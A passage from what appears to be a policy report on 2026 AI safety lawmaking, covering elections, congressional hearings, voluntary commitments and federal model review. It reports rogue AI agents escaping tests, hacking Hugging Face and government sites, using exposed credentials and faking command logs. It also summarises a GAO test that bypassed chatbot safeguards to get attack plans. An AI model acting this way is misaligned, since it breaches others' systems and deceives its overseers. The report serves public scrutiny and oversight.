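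Two of Public First's winning candidates had helped write state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Manny Rutinel, an architect of the Colorado act that the state repealed in May, won in Colorado's 8th District after making AI regulation central to his campaign. Both will bring to Congress experience of how such laws change between the first draft and the final text. Their victories show that writing an AI law need not end a political career, though differences between districts may explain why they won and Bores lost.

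Candidates who benefited from AI money did not always agree with the donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Access to such politicians may still help the network when Congress negotiates a bill, but the effects of that access would be much harder to document than an election result.

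Elon Musk of xAI, the richest AI executive in the campaign, worked outside both networks. He spent more than $445 million on the election, several times what the two networks spent together. No evidence links this spending to a particular request about AI safety law.

### Divisions within the parties

Republicans disagree mainly about whether states should regulate AI. President Trump and his technology adviser David Sacks have pushed to stop them. Some of Trump's allies see unrestrained AI as a threat to workers and families, Weigel reported, and Republican state legislators such as Utah's Doug Fiefia resent federal interference. In Congress, Republicans Celeste Maloy and Nathaniel Moran have put forward AI safety bills with Democrats. Public First also supported Maloy in the election.

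Most Democrats favour some regulation but disagree about how far to go and how closely to work with the industry. Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI, while Jimmy Panetta, whom Leading the Future supported with almost $600,000, stresses "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". House Democrats set up a commission in December 2025 to develop policy "in partnership" with AI companies and others. With $1.6 million in help from Public First, Valerie Foushee, one of the commission's leaders, narrowly won a primary against a more progressive Democrat.

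Another group, Guardrails Alliance, punishes Democrats it considers too close to the industry. It spent over $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Democratic incumbents now have to consider that either Guardrails Alliance or Leading the Future might oppose them.

### Exit polls and data centres

Voters are less divided on AI than their representatives. Gold cites a Pew survey from November 2025 in which nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup poll that September, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development.

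By November 2026 the issue seemed to be affecting votes. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. The wording combines two subjects, so the result doesn't show how many voters cared about dangerous models and how many about a building site near their home.

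Data centres gave many people their first direct reason to oppose the AI industry. Candidates could promise to make companies pay for their own electricity or to let towns refuse new sites. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan, while NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to restrict them. The counts differ, but both show strong opposition.

These disputes made it riskier for politicians to defend AI companies in general. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's "beat China" message "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". But a legislator can satisfy people who worry about electricity prices by regulating electricity, without requiring AI developers to test their models or report losing control of one.

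### What the new Congress can pass

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They can pass bills in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat agrees. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member votes, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

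A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd rule would probably keep most AI safety rules out of it, and Trump could still veto the bill. Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill that it has to pass each year, so that Trump would have to accept the rules or reject the whole bill. Members from both parties were already trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

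The AI safety law most likely to pass is therefore one that some Republicans can support, such as one requiring incident reports and outside audits. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran helps lead. A law requiring a licence for every frontier model would probably be much harder to pass.

Democrats have more power to stop bills than to pass them. Without Democratic votes, neither house can pass a federal limit on how strict state AI laws can be, so Congress is less likely to override the laws in California, New York and Illinois than it was in 2025. The administration can still sue states or withhold money from them. States also gained officials who might use their powers over AI companies. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took attorney general's offices in five states, including Texas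 and Ohio.

### Do new majorities make AI law unstable?

If changing majorities are the main reason AI safety law doesn't last, the rules should change after elections and stay fairly steady between them. Some of the evidence fits this pattern. The federal reporting duty of 2023 ended after Trump returned to office. Lori Trahan switched to a federal floor sixteen days after the 2026 election, though the election may not have been the only reason.

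A new majority explains the state reversals much less well, because the governors of California, New York and Colorado all changed course without losing office. Drafting problems, pressure from companies or the federal government, and AI incidents explain these reversals better.

Repealing a safety law outright would be risky for either party, because voters in both are worried about AI. Even Leading the Future says that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong". But public concern isn't enough to keep the law steady whoever governs. It doesn't settle details such as whether a company should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days, and a new incident can quickly lead to demands for changes, as the Hugging Face attack did in California.

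Public concern therefore seems more likely to stop AI safety laws from being repealed than from being amended. Even its effect on repeal has not faced a hard test, because Democrats have controlled the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois since those states passed their frontier laws, and no new majority has had the chance to repeal one.

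## Hearings and expert staff: what legislators can find out for themselves

The US Congress can find out a good deal about AI products already on the market, but it knows much less about what happens inside the companies, where the incidents of 2026 began. The ignorance that people often blame for weak or unstable AI safety law is therefore only partial.

To write a safety law and check whether it works, a legislature needs staff who can read technical evidence, access to models and incident records, and the power to make companies answer. All three were needed after the Hugging Face attack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had faked some records of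 the commands they ran. METR called this small-scale, but it means a company's own logs may be wrong, and recognizing that takes some expertise.

The researchers also depended on OpenAI for access. According to Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, they could not query the model involved in 95% of the attack activity. They mainly examined activity from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. Only someone with the power to compel answers could have insisted on more access.

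### What Congress lost in 1995 and what it has now

From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment. The office had fewer than 200 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year at the end. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The Republican majority elected in 1994 stopped funding it to save money, and some members complained that its reports came too late to influence votes. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

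Two older bodies do parts of its work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and explains policy options but does not test AI models. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly audits federal programmes, though it has had a science and technology team since 2019.

The GAO's early work on generative AI relied heavily on information from the companies. For a 2024 assessment, it interviewed eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*). The following year it said that it was difficult to make definitive statements about the technology's risks because developers did not disclose some key technical information (FedScoop's *GAO suggests policy reform to mitigate generative AI's human, environmental risks*). Hiring more analysts would not have given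 the GAO that information.

Members of Congress also have few staff. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, who answer constituents' letters and cover every subject from farming to defence. Committees have more specialised staff, but several committees share responsibility for AI. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and to the Commerce Committee in 2025, and the Senate's 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack came from a subcommittee on disaster management.

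A single panel on AI could build expertise, but it would take power from the existing committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to the incumbent, Chuck Schumer, who had not said what he thought of the proposal.

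The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched on 19 November, avoids this dispute because it takes no committee's powers. Its founders plan to have developers, technical experts and officials brief members after serious incidents, and to connect congressional offices with outside experts, according to Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). The caucus also gives members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among the 26 founding members, even though the White House opposes regulating AI.

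The caucus should help members understand evidence, but it cannot issue subpoenas, and House rules give such groups no budget or staff of their own. If a company declines to brief it, the caucus will have to ask a committee for help.

### Part-time legislatures

Most state legislatures have less time and fewer staff than Congress. Utah's meets for 45 days a year, and its members have other jobs. When the White House sent its memo against Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill on 12 February 2026, the legislature had about three weeks left. That left little time to find out what the memo's unexplained national security objection meant, let alone answer it.

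California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, all have legislatures that sit for much of the year. This fits the idea that capacity matters, but all three are also large, Democratic-led states, and three cases are too few to separate these explanations. Part-time legislatures can make up for their lack of staff by copying another state's text, as Fiefia largely did, and by drawing on what members know from other jobs, as he drew on his time at Google.

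### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

Altman first testified to the Senate on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. He also proposed safety standards, independent audits, and tests for dangers such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto the internet. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, so the senators heard incompatible recommendations from two companies that understood the technology.

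Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, led that hearing. In September 2023 they published an outline for a law with a licensing body. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already asked for licensing in his testimony, which may have influenced the outline. The outline never became law, so OpenAI was never subject to the licensing he had recommended.

On 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light federal framework and said it would be very hard to comply with 50 different sets of state rules. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards, Altman said this could help but was not necessary.

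He may have had good reasons to change his mind. By 2025 OpenAI had more competitors, including Chinese ones, and a slow licensing office could have hurt it more. The politics had changed too, since the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and President Trump were both hostile to strict rules. But the hearing format did not require him to explain which of his earlier arguments he now thought were wrong. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, he took a similar line when he visited Washington in June 2026, telling Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring approval for models.

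By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for "mandatory national AI safety requirements". Mandatory requirements need not include a licence, so this was not necessarily a return to Altman's 2023 support for licensing. Testimony is useful evidence of what a company wants at the time, but legislators who build a law around it may find that the company's position has changed before they vote.

### The AI Insight Forums

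Between September and December 2023, Schumer and three other senators held nine private meetings called the AI Insight Forums. The first brought Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and other executives together with labour and civil rights leaders and more than 60 senators. Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. More than 150 people took part over the series, including academics and critics of the industry.

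Privacy can make people more candid, and some senators probably learned more in private than they would have from a televised hearing with five minutes for each questioner. But nobody outside the room can compare what a company said there with what it later asked for. The show of hands settled little, because people who agree that the government should have a role can still disagree about licensing, liability and state law.

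In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and left most of the rules to the committees. No frontier safety law followed, even though senators had been briefed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the House

After the incidents of 2026, legislators had much more specific questions to ask. OpenAI said after the Hugging Face attack that its agents had also used exposed credentials to access accounts on four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Google and Meta later reported incidents of their own. Some of OpenAI's agents had reached Australian government websites as early as June.

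On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and other House Democrats sent three letters. In one, they asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold public hearings with AI chief executives under oath. In the others, they gave OpenAI and Anthropic questions to answer by 24 August. Twenty-two members signed the letter to Anthropic. The 29 who signed the letter to OpenAI asked how it monitored agents during tests and whether the models had evaded its controls (Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*).

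Democrats were in the minority and could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena, so the companies could decide how much to answer. OpenAI replied that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", would watch its agents' actions more closely and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. The reply did not include a log of the hack.

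Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) called both companies' replies "insufficient". Anthropic had not released its logs either, and had not fully answered most of the questions. It had not said, for example, how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised container. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to send more information.

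Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had provided some of the logs on 31 August. Two days later, Casar said in a statement that OpenAI had failed to release them, and he is the better source on what his office had received.

OpenAI had some reason for caution, since complete logs could reveal security weaknesses or information about the organisations its agents had attacked. But it could have offered members a confidential inspection or an edited version. Casar did not accept METR's visit as a substitute for public release, because OpenAI had chosen the investigators and supervised their access. METR took no payment from OpenAI, which makes its findings more credible but did not give it more access.

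Hawley had more formal authority because he belonged to the majority party and chaired a subcommittee. On 9 September he sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for documents by 1 October. He asked why the company had continued its tests after seeing signs of rogue behaviour, and requested a list of every such incident. Blumenthal wrote to Altman separately about reports that agents had used public websites to coordinate (CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*). Both senators had heard Altman recommend licensing in 2023, but no licensing requirement was in place.

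A week after Hawley's letter, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They complained that OpenAI had been unaware for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Johnson then cancelled a day of votes, and the House left early for a recess that lasted through the elections.

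Casar's group kept asking, and by the end of October, 20 House Democrats had urged Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until there was independent oversight (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). By then, the letters had produced a few new facts and several promises about safeguards, but no federal law.

The majority decides which hearings are held and on what subjects. On 1 December a House Science subcommittee held one on how AI was improving American lives. The witness list in the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) included the mathematician Terence Tao and a biotechnology executive, but nobody from a frontier developer. Democrats will control the agenda from January. Senator Ed Markey has already joked that companies will need "new forests" to supply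 the paper for the subpoenas.

### The Australian hearing

Australia's parliament learned more from a public hearing on 6 October. OpenAI's agents had taken non-public statistics from a website of Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. The company learned of this in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

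Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but now thought it better to tell people early with partial information. Kwon also agreed with a questioner's suggestion that Australia "might not have discovered" the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported this admission. It also reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

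OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and to review its agents' tests back to November 2025. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for further incidents. At that rate, the Office of Technology Assessment's last annual budget would have lasted about six weeks, ignoring inflation. A legislature is unlikely to duplicate a search on that scale, so it needs a way to check samples of the company's work.

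Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had looked for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

An earlier Senate committee had been less successful. Its 2024 inquiry complained of companies' "disappointing avoidance" of its questions and called for an AI law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, 17 months after the inquiry's final report. By then it had dropped its plans for a dedicated AI Act.

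After the 2026 hearing, things moved faster:

- **12 October.** The committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. They recommended independent safety audits and clear deadlines for reporting incidents (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*).
- **10 November.** The government announced that it would legislate for independent evaluation of frontier models, published safety frameworks and rapid incident reports, with a new regulator to enforce them (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)). It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate official review of the breach.
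- **By 2 December.** The committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations. It wanted evaluators inside the companies to have "employee-like access" (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)).

None of this had changed the law by early December, and the government had not published a draft bill. The hearing also did not lead to the decision to legislate, because Albanese had announced national AI standards in July, before the government knew about the breach, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*. That announcement dealt largely with data centres and payment for creative work. The breach and the inquiries better explain why incident reporting and a safety regulator became so prominent in November.

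OpenAI and Anthropic supported mandatory reporting before the government announced it, but the government was already considering it when the companies testified. They deserve credit for not opposing the measure, but there is no good evidence that they caused it.

The committee also proposed barring regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies are required to report to certain authorities. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on the evidence they found. The restriction would make companies less afraid to report an incident early, when they know little about it. But if a regulator could never have found the incident by itself, as Kwon accepted might have been true of the Medicare breach, a company could escape a penalty for serious negligence by reporting it.

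### The GAO's covert test

In spring 2026 the GAO tested four popular chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked it to find out how malicious people could use commercial AI. She was in the minority and could not have forced the companies to hand over their own test results, but the GAO needed only products that anyone could use.

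GAO investigators gave two chatbots a scenario involving mass casualties and gave two others a scenario involving economic harm from an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots refused some requests or triggered other safeguards. The investigators got around these and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The GAO consulted experts and judged the resulting plans "largely viable". It withheld the prompts and did not say which chatbot gave which answers.

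FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes the GAO's covert test as a departure from its usual reviews of government. The test differed just as much from the office's 2024 interviews with developers. A covert test shows how a model responds when someone persists with dangerous requests, even if the company has told an interviewer that the model refuses them.

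The companies raised several objections:

- Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. It also questioned whether chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search.
- OpenAI said the report did not always separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. It replayed requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer answers, though nobody outside the company had verified this.
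- Google said the GAO had tested earlier models and that it had continued to improve them.
- SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had strengthened its safeguards since the tests.

Anthropic's question about internet searches matters most. The GAO said the details were not novel, but that AI had produced plans in hours that could otherwise have taken weeks or months (CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*). It did not test this by giving a second group the same task without a chatbot. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the GAO agreed such a comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its work. The test is therefore good evidence that people could bypass the safeguards, but weaker evidence of how much danger the chatbots added.

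The GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the chatbots. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and the report was not public until 18 November. By then at least some of the companies had replaced the models it had tested. A legislature that wants current evidence would need such tests repeated regularly, which the government testing bodies CAISI and UK AISI could do. It would also need access to unreleased models, because covert testing of public chatbots could not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were escaping from an internal test.

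Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January and plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks. Unlike the senators in 2023, she will be able to ask executives about results their companies did not produce.

### Informed legislators still disagree

In September 2026 Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building frontier AI to know the technology's details, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the industry (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*). He was right about the gap in technical knowledge, but some of the members who disagree most about AI law know the subject well.

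Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science. Don Beyer has taken graduate courses in the field. All three want safety rules, but each co-wrote a different bill: Obernolte the FRONTIER Act, Lieu the AI Kill Switch Act and Beyer the SAFE AI Act. Obernolte and his co-author, Lori Trahan, agreed on detailed definitions and audits but have since disagreed over whether states may pass stricter laws. Knowing more about AI models would not settle that question.

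New York is a harder test of the theory, because a lack of information does not explain what its legislators did. In June 2025 they passed a broad definition of reportable incidents, which was a good answer to a technical problem, then gave it up in negotiations with a governor who wanted to match California's law.

Australia's 2024 inquiry supports the same conclusion. Coalition senators James McGrath and Linda Reynolds heard the same evidence as their colleagues but wrote a separate report that put more weight on the opportunities AI could bring (McGrath and Reynolds, in *Dissenting report*). Two years later, the committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair agreed on independent audits within a week of the OpenAI hearing. The breach of a government website probably did more to produce this agreement than any improvement in their technical knowledge.

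Ignorance is a much bigger obstacle once a law is in force. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do or whether companies kept their commitments. The GAO's test shows that the claim about capabilities is too strong, at least for released chatbots. The claim about commitments is harder to dispute. California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, yet Casar could not even find out how often Anthropic's models had left their containers.

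## Voluntary commitments to the White House, 2023 to 2026

AI companies made eight safety commitments to President Biden, starting in July 2023, and agreed to a one-page safety accord with President Trump in September 2026. Some have also let federal agencies test their models before release. These promises carry no penalties of their own, but since June 2026 the largest developers have had good reason to doubt that they can freely refuse a federal request to hold back a model.

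### The commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The other four commitments were to reward outsiders who find flaws, develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

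The July text applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company whose new model only matched OpenAI's GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so the commitments still stand. Trump revoked Biden's later executive order on AI, which included binding rules, but he did not cancel the commitments.

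### Did the companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of whether companies kept their commitments. The team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it, and searched the public documents of all 16 companies up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team then settled the rest.

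The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its table, because Palantir gets no points in the text and full marks in the table. Both averages are low, but companies have a reason not to publish how they protect weights from theft.

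The average of 35% for testing is harder to excuse. A company can say it tested a model for biological and cyber risks without revealing anything dangerous, but only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for every type of risk they had promised to examine.

High scores do not prove that the commitments worked. Every company reported what its models could do, but such reports also advertise the models. The average score for identifying AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks. Wang and colleagues could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, which would at least show what the companies did to keep them.

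### Biden's reporting duty and the testing agreements

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 added a binding requirement for companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so the requirement lasted less than 15 months. He had campaigned on repealing the order as a hindrance to innovation, and that is enough to explain his decision, whether or not any company asked for it.

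In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their major new models before and after release. The institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not include all frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even so, of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues studied, only these two had documented sharing non-public information with the government.

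The institute survived the change of president, but in 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

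Under that name it published guidance, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, that recommends ten practices for companies whose agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. These include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before restarting them, and notifying the government. The guidance covers the kind of incident that fell below California's reporting threshold, but it is voluntary.

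### The Seoul commitments and how frameworks became law

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. They agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework.

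*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also found the 12 published frameworks weak. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, compared them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, so the limits of current knowledge do not fully explain the low scores.

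Anthropic's scores of 80% in the first study and 34% in the second measure different things. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises, while Stelling and colleagues judged how much the frameworks promised. Many of the frameworks' commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

Anthropic and some other developers already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and more companies published them afterwards. California's SB 53 then made publication compulsory for large developers, and New York and Illinois later copied the requirement.

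Only part of the Seoul promise became state law. None of the three states sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop, now that New York has dropped its deployment ban. The promise to stop is therefore still voluntary, and companies can change it.

### Anthropic's pause pledge and the outside evaluators

In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, and that it wanted to avoid slowing its development.

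A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models may come from developers that take fewer precautions. But several companies are usually close to the frontier, so the exception could apply most of the time, and Anthropic decides whether its own lead is significant. A pledge to pause is most useful when competition tempts a company to take risks, and the new policy drops the pledge in that situation.

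The change came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law penalizes companies for breaking their frameworks, which gives them a reason to remove firm promises. There is no evidence that this motivated Anthropic, and competition is enough to explain the change.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This could give evaluators far better access than METR's researchers had during their six days at OpenAI, but the companies would still set the terms. Both companies have since agreed, under the accord with Trump, to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, although that auditor need not work inside the company. In November Amodei asked Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would prevent a company from withdrawing them when they became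 inconvenient.

### The 2026 order on review before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Trump administration, which had come to office promising fewer rules for AI, began to consider reviewing models before release. An early draft of an executive order would have made the review compulsory, and a later draft gave the government 90 days for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

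Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June was voluntary and allowed 30 days. The timing suggests that the callers had some influence, but Mitchell names no company or specific request, so the account is not enough to credit or blame a particular developer.

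The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the review should work:

1. The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of cyber capabilities, which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
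4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, for example from among companies that run critical infrastructure.

The review is narrower than the state laws because it depends on cyber capabilities alone. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

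### Is the review voluntary in practice?

That clause only prevents officials from using the order itself as the basis for a licence. They kept their other powers, and ten days later they used one of them:

- **12 June.** The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but the public lost access as well. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.
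- **26 June.** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news".
- **8 July.** Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.
- **Early August.** The administration finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

Critics with different politics call this licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as an involuntary approval regime in practice, although the foundation supports a federal frontier law.

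They are right that OpenAI had little freedom to refuse. It received the request while a competitor's models were still offline, and then waited for the government before launching widely. But the Anthropic case does not show that the government punishes companies for declining a review, because the framework did not exist yet and the stated concern was security. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Two cases in one month also do not show that every new model now needs approval. The review is legally voluntary, but the leading developers have reason to fear what would happen if they refused, though a small company whose model is poor at hacking probably does not.

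This arrangement can be worse for developers than a formal licence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let developers contest a suspension at a hearing and in court. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot know whether it contains similar protections. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over being designated a supply chain risk.

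Secrecy may also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the framework by September, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) supported voluntary review but warned of such an advantage on the day Trump signed the order. Some secrecy is reasonable, since published tests could help people build models that evade them. But De Mooy points out that the government has long published which encryption and computer hardware its export rules cover, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

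### The White House Accord

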